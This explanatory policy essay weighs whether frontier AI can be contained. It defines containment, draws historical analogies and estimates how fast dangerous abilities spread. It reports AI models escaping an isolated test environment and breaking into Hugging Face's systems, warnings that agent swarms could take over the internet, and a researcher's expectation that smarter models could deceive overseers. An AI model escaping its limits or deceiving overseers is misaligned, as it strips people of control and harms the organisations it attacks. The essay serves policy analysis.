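# Can powerful AI be contained, and what can states and individuals do if it cannot?

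## What it means to contain AI

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence. Their programs learn from very large amounts of data and can then write software, answer scientific questions and operate other computers with little supervision. The best of these programs at any given time are usually called "frontier models". Ministers responsible for them and citizens outside the industry will want to know whether anyone can keep such systems in check, and what can still be done if nobody can.

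"Containment" is the common word for keeping powerful AI in check. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), the word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and people now hear it mostly in connection with nuclear power. The first sense is about limiting spread across borders, and the second is about keeping dangerous material inside an operating plant. Discussions of AI use the word in both senses, and also to mean preventing anyone from building powerful AI at all.

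*Frontier AI employees alarmed*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to release their newest models, keep them for internal use only, or stop developing them.

### Who builds frontier models, and what people fear

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead AI development in late 2026. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra close together in *AI #195* (2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow, and Mowshowitz considers the gap large in *AI #197* (2026). The field is small partly because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

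The most familiar fear is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states will misuse AI to break into critical systems or make biological weapons. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

Loss of control would mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would require. By September, after AI models had broken into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months unless safeguards improved. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* also reports Amodei's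 estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. These figures are personal judgements, since there is no body of past cases from which to calculate them.

Another concern is concentration of power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because most of what people read and hear will reach them through AI. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose main concern is human extinction, also sees a danger here. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone able to steer a superintelligence (an AI far beyond people at nearly all intellectual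 tasks) would hold enormous power even if nothing else went wrong.

The last fear is hard to address together with the other two, because many safeguards against misuse or loss of control leave AI in fewer hands. Some advocates of strict containment concede this. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four possible futures by their risks. Their preferred future, a worldwide halt to frontier development, is rated "low" risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for locking in a bad political order.

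### Three meanings of containment

Containment can mean any of the following:

- Preventing development. Nobody builds the system, or nobody builds it yet. Barnett and Scher want states to set up an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop frontier development on demand, and eventually to use it for a moratorium that could last decades. A milder version came from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in November 2026. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up.
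- Limiting who has an ability. The system exists, but only some people or states can use what it can do. Policy writers often call this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control.
- Keeping a running system within set limits. The system exists and is at work, and its operators restrict what it can reach and do. In practice this means giving it less autonomy, choosing which tools it may use, and stopping it from operating outside its intended environment.

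Any of the three can hold while another fails. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that a research model OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. The restrictions on who could access that model had held, but the limits on the running system had failed.

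The reverse is just as possible. A criminal who downloads a capable model and runs it on a private machine may find that it stays within every limit he sets, and still use it to harm people. A worldwide halt could stop all new models but would leave existing copies where they are. A company might build a superintelligence, share it with no one and keep it securely isolated. Only the attempt to prevent development would have failed, but anyone who shares LeCun's worry would still have good reason for alarm.

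The three affect one another. A model that nobody builds cannot spread or escape, so preventing development, where it works, makes the other two unnecessary for that model. A running system that gets onto the open internet might also, in principle, copy itself to other machines, and developers would then have lost control over who has it as well as what it does.

### From chips to copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a frontier model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Access to these chips is the earliest point at which AI could be contained. A government that controls who obtains them, or knows where they are, has some influence over who can develop a frontier model and, potentially, over whether anyone does.

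Developers also need data, so they collect and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. They can remove some dangerous knowledge at this stage. During pre-training, the model processes these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units, whenever it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers then train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want. Post-training takes less computing power but more human labour, and it shapes much of the model's character as a product. A rule against development has to take effect before or during these stages, because afterwards the model already exists.

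An AI model is physically a set of numbers, called weights, stored on a disk. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so who can use it depends on how well the file is guarded and on what the developer decides to do with it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers reach the model only through its own service, such as a chat website or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, shut out a customer or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. (Open source is a stricter term, which usually also covers the training code and data.) Open-weight models are valuable to researchers and businesses, particularly those with little money, but users can remove their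 safeguards more easily and run them where no one is monitoring. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them or limit who has the model, and keeping it within limits depends on each person who runs it.

Before a model does useful work, developers usually build it into a larger system with filters, web access and software that lets it plan and carry out tasks. A model equipped to pursue goals in this way is an AI agent. Limits on the running system cover which networks it can reach, which passwords it holds, who reviews its actions and who can turn it off. Companies run new models internally before releasing them, both for testing and for their own work, so a system may need limits months before the public hears of it.

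The last stage is copying, which does not require the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this for legitimate reasons, mostly to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own products. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can pass a closed model's abilities to people the developer never meant to have them.

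In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this, alleging that they drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If this is true, they didn't need to steal the weights, because paid access was enough. Limiting who has an ability therefore takes more than guarding the weights, since any answer a closed model gives a customer could be used to train another model.

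### Containment and alignment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, has done more than most to popularize the term "containment". In a post of 7 January 2026, reported in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he distinguished it from alignment, the more common term in AI research. Containment is the ability to set and enforce limits on a system's freedom to act, while alignment means that the system reflects human values and acts in humanity's interests. Suleyman complained that the industry pursues alignment without securing containment, and said that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely".

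Suppose a company has an AI agent repair its accounting software. The company contains the agent by giving it no means of making payments, and the agent is aligned if it would not take the company's money even when it could. The company would like both, because a restriction protects it even if training has gone wrong unnoticed, and good aims protect it where somebody has forgotten a restriction.

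Whether containment can come first is less clear for very capable systems. One researcher quoted by Tom's Hardware expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", and many current safety schemes to stop working at that point. If so, limits that people design and supervise would hold only while the system did not try to defeat them, and containment would depend on alignment. Suleyman wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an essay for Microsoft AI, that no developer or safety researcher had offered a reassuring answer to this problem, and that a system able to keep improving itself would need containing and aligning "constantly, in perpetuity".

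Suleyman's January post uses "containment" to mean limits on a running system. Suleyman uses the word more broadly elsewhere, including in a historical argument that powerful technologies tend to spread. In 2023 Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI, which would restrict who may build or operate it. By the end of November 2026 Suleyman's position also included not building some systems at all: "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

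### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Whichever kind of containment a government chooses, it must also decide what level of AI to target. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most capable systems at any given time. For example, a government might limit how many organisations can build the largest computing clusters, which may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid, and the aim is to keep that ability from criminals however cheap it becomes.

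The difference matters because training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it. The rising expense keeps the number of contenders small. But Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls on chips can therefore be a realistic way to limit who reaches the frontier and still be useless for stopping someone from putting eight processors in a basement.

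Toner compares AI to an imaginary nuclear technology in which a bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that trying to keep dangerous abilities from criminals indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective, and prefers to use the time before those abilities spread to build defences. The argument covers only misuse. Toner expressly excludes loss of control, and is less confident that societies could adapt to it.

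Limiting who has an ability can involve either sort of target. A government that wants to keep a rival state from training the world's best model has a frontier target, and one that wants to keep a particular hacking skill from criminal gangs has a fixed-capability target, even if both begin by restricting chips. Preventing development is harder to classify. A ban on systems above a certain level would at first concern only the few organisations with enormous clusters. But Barnett and Scher think a halt might need to last decades, and in that time the cost of reaching the forbidden level could fall, so that the ban would have to cover more and more people. How far the cost fell would depend partly on the ban itself, since better chips and training methods lower it, and a strict enough halt would slow work on both.

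## The argument from history that powerful technologies always spread

The best-known historical argument against containment is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, although the book ends by calling for containment. Its first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its last two are "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment".

### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

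The case for "not possible" comes down to three statements:

1. Every foundational technology so far has become cheaper and easier to use, and has spread widely.
2. The incentives to develop and sell AI are immense, so people will push it at least as hard as they pushed earlier technologies.
3. AI will therefore spread widely too.

As evidence that powerful technologies spread, Suleyman (2024) points out in *Containment for AI* that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. In the 1870s a few German workshops had working internal combustion engines, and the world now has more than two billion. In an interview with Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*, Suleyman listed geopolitical competition, huge financial rewards and an open research culture as incentives behind the spread of AI. AI is also useful for almost everything, so almost everyone has some reason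 to want it.

The argument generalizes from past cases, and its weak point is the word "foundational". People tend to call a technology foundational after it has spread, so a list of foundational technologies will contain few that stayed rare. The argument also doesn't show how fast a technology will spread. Engines took about a century to go from a few workshops to everywhere, and a government building defences needs to know whether it has two years or fifty.

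Suleyman told Heuer that containment looks almost impossible but "must be possible, for all our sakes". Without it, cheap AI and synthetic biology could let a small group with a laptop or a local laboratory do damage that once took an army. This explains why containment is needed but gives no reason to think it can be achieved.

Separating two meanings of "containment" resolves part of the contradiction. The historical argument is about whether technologies spread. But in an excerpt from the book in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage, and in his 2024 essay he says the aim is to keep AI safe and controlled without stopping it. Someone could consistently believe that AI will reach everyone and that societies can still govern its use. However, Suleyman's definition also includes stopping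 some technologies from proliferating in the first place, and his own account of history counts against that part.

Suleyman proposes ten broad steps. He wants a research programme on AI safety and biosafety on the scale of the Apollo programme, audits to check that safety measures work, and the use of bottlenecks in chip supply to gain time by slowing development. He wants critics of AI to help build it, and companies to pursue goals besides profit. He argues that governments should build technology themselves so that they understand what they regulate, and should negotiate treaties against the spread of the most dangerous abilities. He also wants developers to share their failures openly and the public to form a mass movement to demand checks on AI. The tenth step is to make the other nine reinforce one another.

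Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs reviewed Suleyman's book in *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They find the arguments that containment is "not possible" compelling, but say professional historians would call the wave metaphor simplistic. They are much more critical of the remedies, and call several of them "deeply naive and unrealistic". An international safety programme would be more like ending poverty, where people disagree about the goal as well as the means, than like landing on the moon, which was a hard engineering problem with a clear end point. The reviewers also ask who would carry out the steps. Suleyman concedes that there is no functional "we" to act for humanity, and proposes building one. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that the European Union or the United States could set rules for the world, or that any existing body could detect dangerous AI development everywhere.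 They suspect Suleyman of the "pessimism aversion" that he warns his readers about.

These objections leave the induction itself alone. A better test is to look at technologies that governments or scientists have tried to hold back.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a larger exception than Suleyman suggests when he calls them at best "a very partial and uneasy exception". In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired it, according to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. One of them, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they abandoned.

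The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain in which most states forgo nuclear weapons and those that have them agree to move towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. They can do this because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes an industrial plant.

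Control of the material for nuclear weapons has held for decades, but secrecy protected the knowledge of how to build them for only a few years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, recounts how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949.

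In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and military confrontation, among other things. Iran is the latest example. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) had still not regained full access, and its head said that the status of Iran's enriched uranium needed urgent attention. By June 2026, the IAEA (2026) was warning that the conflict had damaged the inspection system.

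Wider arms control arrangements are also weakening. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine states hold about 12,187 warheads. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a document at a third consecutive review conference. Suleyman is right that the weapons remain dangerous and that luck has played a part in avoiding disaster. But this is evidence about the danger from existing arsenals. His argument was about spread, and nuclear weapons have not spread as the printing press did.

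### Encryption

The American attempt to control encryption went much worse. Until the 1970s, strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, was almost entirely a government concern. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. It tried and failed to stop public funding for the research.

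Officials turned to export law. As Vermeer describes, the government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could not sell strong ones abroad without passing a national security review. The main way to pass was "key escrow", which meant keeping a decryption key in reserve for authorised requests.

By the 1990s the export controls were hurting a large industry, because banks, shops and hospitals needed secure connections over the internet. The restricted technology was also mostly knowledge and software. Programmers distributed free encryption programs, and the government opened a criminal investigation into one of them. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of a restricted algorithm. American courts began to treat publishing code as a free speech issue. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use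 of cryptography would do more good than harm. The government dropped most of the controls within a few years.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide use of strong encryption, but that motivated users, perhaps the people who most worried the security agencies, obtained it anyway. Much of the harm fell on ordinary users. Engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which left security holes that remained after the policy ended. In 2023 researchers found a related weakness in a radio standard that emergency services use. There is also some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

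### Biological weapons and gene editing

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it has no inspection body. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, much of it under civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow acknowledged the truth only in 1992.

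Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, treats the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what most of the world condemns. One of the two most powerful states broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years, which was a serious failure for the convention but is weaker evidence that such weapons always spread. Other states gave up or limited their programmes, although doubts about the weapons' military usefulness may have mattered as much as the law.

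Restraint in genetics began with the scientists. In the early 1970s, when researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms, many leading laboratories voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which work could resume.

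Heritable gene editing is a later and less clear-cut case. CRISPR, a tool that researchers had adapted for gene editing by 2013, made it practical to alter a human embryo so that the resulting person would pass the changes on to any children. Scientists quickly called for a halt to clinical use. But in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first babies from embryos edited to resist HIV. His work broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

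Vermeer calls the episode a failure of governance, partly because other researchers knew about it and did not stop it. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, reads the same history more hopefully in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observes that human genetic modification could make a country more competitive, yet countries had barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement among them. Both readings are fair, because the norm did not prevent a determined individual from acting, but his example had not set off a race by the time Grace wrote.

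### What separates the cases

Four features help explain why restraint held better in some of these cases than in others. AI has two rows in the comparison because training a frontier model and possessing a finished one are very different activities.

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Visible violations | Commercial value | Free copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | Often: plants and tests | None for the weapon itself | No |
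| Encryption | None | Rarely | Very high | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Weak: ordinary laboratories can serve | Rarely | Almost none | Partly: germs multiply, but weapons take skilled work |
| Heritable gene editing | Some: embryos, clinics and patients | Sometimes, often after the event | Potentially large | No |
| Training a frontier AI model | Strong for now: advanced chips | Partly: large data centres, but not their purpose | Very high | No |
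| Using a finished AI model | Weak, and weaker as computing gets cheaper | Rarely | Very high | Yes, for anyone with the weights |

Writers disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say it has none comparable to enriched uranium, since the main techniques are widely known and rival states can match frontier abilities within months. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips as governments control nuclear material. In one of them, a 2024 study, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Toner's distinction resolves much of this disagreement, since she argues that chip controls are far better suited to restricting frontier AI than to restricting a fixed level of capability.

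AI development is harder to detect than nuclear power development. Reactor construction is noticeable early, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in its commercial value. Nobody sells nuclear weapons to consumers, and the treaty system could offer states peaceful nuclear power while restricting the weapon. With AI, the model that earns money may also be the dangerous one. Korzekwa adds that an AI developer can collect the gains by charging its users directly. Artificially cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year, but everyone would benefit, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. The encryption controls collapsed under commercial pressure, and Vermeer advises governments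 against any AI policy that sets national security against the economy.

The ease of copying AI models is an even clearer reason to expect them to spread. A thief with a stolen bomb design still needs uranium, whereas stolen model weights are the finished product. For this reason, Vermeer warns against policies that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

By these measures, Suleyman's induction is much stronger for finished models than for frontier training. Restricting an ability that already exists in a downloadable file is roughly like restricting encryption in the 1990s, when controls inconvenienced most people but stopped few determined ones. Training the next frontier model still depends on scarce equipment, so the nuclear record offers some hope to those who want to limit it.

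That record may be too low a standard for AI, however. Having ten nuclear states instead of the 25 Kennedy warned of counts as a success because the danger grows roughly with the number of states and weapons. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a regime as effective as the nuclear one would not be enough.

Four cases cannot show which of the features matters most, and gene editing shows that other factors matter too. Its bottleneck is modest and its potential value is large, yet restraint has mostly held because the relevant scientists were few, shared professional norms and worked under strict medical rules. The AI workforce is much larger and has no such agreement about the risks. When campaigners published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, developers ignored it, including many who had signed it.

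### Forgotten technologies

Any sample of famous technologies leaves out the ones nobody built. Maas argues that this biases people towards thinking restraint is impossible. People remember new weapons and broken treaties but mostly forget abandoned projects. Those who do learn of an abandoned project often assume that it could never have worked, or that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it.

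His examples include radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years. Maas estimates that there are about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

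Not every case on the list is good evidence that people can resist a tempting technology. Some projects died because they cost too much or something cheaper did the same job. Others were abandoned in only one country. The Soviet Union cancelled an early national computer network, but the internet was still developed elsewhere. Maas also accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier with other technologies, such as a long and uncertain path to any payoff, a single institution in charge, and an absence of profitable products along the way (AI companies earn money at every stage).

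Grace offers examples where the temptation was stronger. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Safety rules have also made nuclear power far more expensive. According to Korzekwa, they raised the cost of building a plant in the United States roughly tenfold. Companies also built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Some of this restraint was probably a mistake, but it shows that caution can hold back a valuable technology for decades without a worldwide agreement.

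A more careful version of the inevitability thesis allows for this kind of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide, unless research effectively stops. It sets no date, so someone could accept it in full and still think that a thirty-year delay was possible and very valuable.

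### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Beliefs about technology can shape what people build, even when the beliefs are false. Maas reports that for centuries hardly anyone in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. A belief that nobody can stop a technology could have the opposite effect, by persuading each developer that holding back is pointless. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say more generally that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history "has real consequences".

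A simple game from Grace shows how this could happen. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs both players ten units and leaves nothing to take. The first player's average results are:

| | Second player abstains | Second player builds |
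|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −1 | −6 |
| First player abstains | 0 | −10 |

The first player does better to abstain if the second abstains (zero rather than minus one) and to build if the second builds (minus six rather than minus ten). Each player's best move is therefore to copy the other, so two players who are both convinced that the other will build end up at minus six when both could have had zero.

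With these payoffs, what each player expects the other to do decides the outcome when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range building is always the better choice, and above it abstaining is. Grace invented the numbers for illustration, and the loss from a real catastrophe would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss were a hundred units, the range would run from about 8 to 90 per cent. The game also assumes that both players agree about the danger. Real developers disagree, and one who thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny will build regardless of what the others are expected to do.

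## How long a dangerous ability stays with the company that built it first

The historical cases give good reason to expect finished AI models to spread, but they don't show how quickly. An ability that first appears in one company's frontier model can reach other people in two main ways. Other developers can train their own models with the same ability, which more of them can afford to do as costs fall, or a developer that has matched the ability can publish an open-weight model. Someone with little money would have to wait years for training costs to fall far enough, but open releases have so far cut the wait to months.

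### Rebuilding an ability as costs fall

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that chips now provide more computing power per dollar, and that better training methods need less of it for the same result. This progress has two effects:

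- The access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead as well.

If the cost of training a given model falls a thousandfold, a developer with $500,000 can train what once took $500 million, while a developer that still spends $500 million gets what would once have taken $500 billion. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and stay ahead even as their older abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink where performance nears a ceiling, as it did long ago for programs that read handwritten digits. They conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

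However, a company's lasting lead does not keep a particular dangerous ability from criminals, who may need only an older model. A simple formula roughly estimates how long such a model stays too expensive for a newcomer to train.

Call the first developer's training cost C, and suppose that the cost of matching its model halves every h months. After t months the cost is C × (1/2)^(t/h). A newcomer with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which happens when

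t = h × log₂(C/B)

The logarithm is the number of times the cost has to halve. If C is $500 million and B is $500,000, the cost has to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. Both figures are illustrative, though $500 million is realistic for a leading system. The newcomer waits about 80 months if h is eight months, and about 40 if h is four. A newcomer with ten times as much money, $5 million, would shorten the wait by only about a third, saving about 27 months in the slower case and 13 in the faster one.

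The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two other estimates alongside it, equivalent to halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. More recent estimates of the rate of progress are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the computing power needed to reach a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) focuses on catching up, which is what matters for spread. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power so far, and estimates that the computing power needed falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method.

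| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Halving time (h) | Wait for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 8 months | 80 months |
| Epoch AI, slow end of range | 2-fold | 12 months | 120 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 36 months |
| Epoch AI, fast end of range | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 21 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 29 months |
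| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 20 months |

A reasonable current value for h is therefore about three and a half months, but this estimate is unreliable. Developers often keep their computing use secret, and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) become too easy within a few years. Ho also accepts that a critic may have shown the true rate to be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated.

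These figures cover training methods and data only. Chip performance for the same money also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Including this growth shortens the wait under Ho's best guess from 36 months to about 32. The same paper warns that AI could speed up the research itself, which would shorten h further.

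Small newcomers may have to wait longer than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured progress depends on training at large scale. In one comparison, a modern model design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would miss part of that gain. But the experiments were tiny by industry standards, and Ho points out that the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach frontier scale.

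Ho thinks much of the rest comes from better data, including the outputs of stronger models, which small developers can also use. In an early example of distillation, researchers kept 97 per cent of a language model's abilities with 3 per cent of the original computing budget. That equals about five halvings of the computing needed, which would otherwise take a year and a half at Ho's best guess. Distillation may not work as well for a frontier model's abilities.

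The formula also leaves out staff, failed experiments and the cost of running a finished model. Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops five- to tenfold a year.

Even on the slow estimates, cost only temporarily prevents others from building an AI with a given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could no longer contain dangerous AI by controlling computing power if one consumer chip were enough to train it. But on most of these estimates, someone with $500,000 would still have to wait two to seven years to afford the same ability, which would leave useful time to prepare.

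### What an open release changes

Someone who downloads a model does not have to train it. If a developer publishes the weights of a matching model six months after the original appears, the newcomer with $500,000 and a newcomer with $5,000 both wait six months, whatever h is. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat publication as a way around the cost barrier. The wait then depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

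Running a very large model still takes equipment. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the software organisation Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla describes such a model as open but says most people who have it cannot run it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used.

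The computing power needed to run a model is a modest obstacle, because criminals can rent it as businesses do and small models improve quickly. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

### Measuring the lag

Hacking is among the most worrying AI abilities, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models to find which had performed about as well.

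One part of the study gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks that tested particular cybersecurity skills. Eighteen of the tasks were suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

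The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack alone on a simulated network. Each model had ten attempts at the main exercise, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than another Claude model about as old as Opus 4.5. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

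The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. These had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success in them does not show that a model could attack a well-protected company. However, the researchers did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only cybersecurity, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

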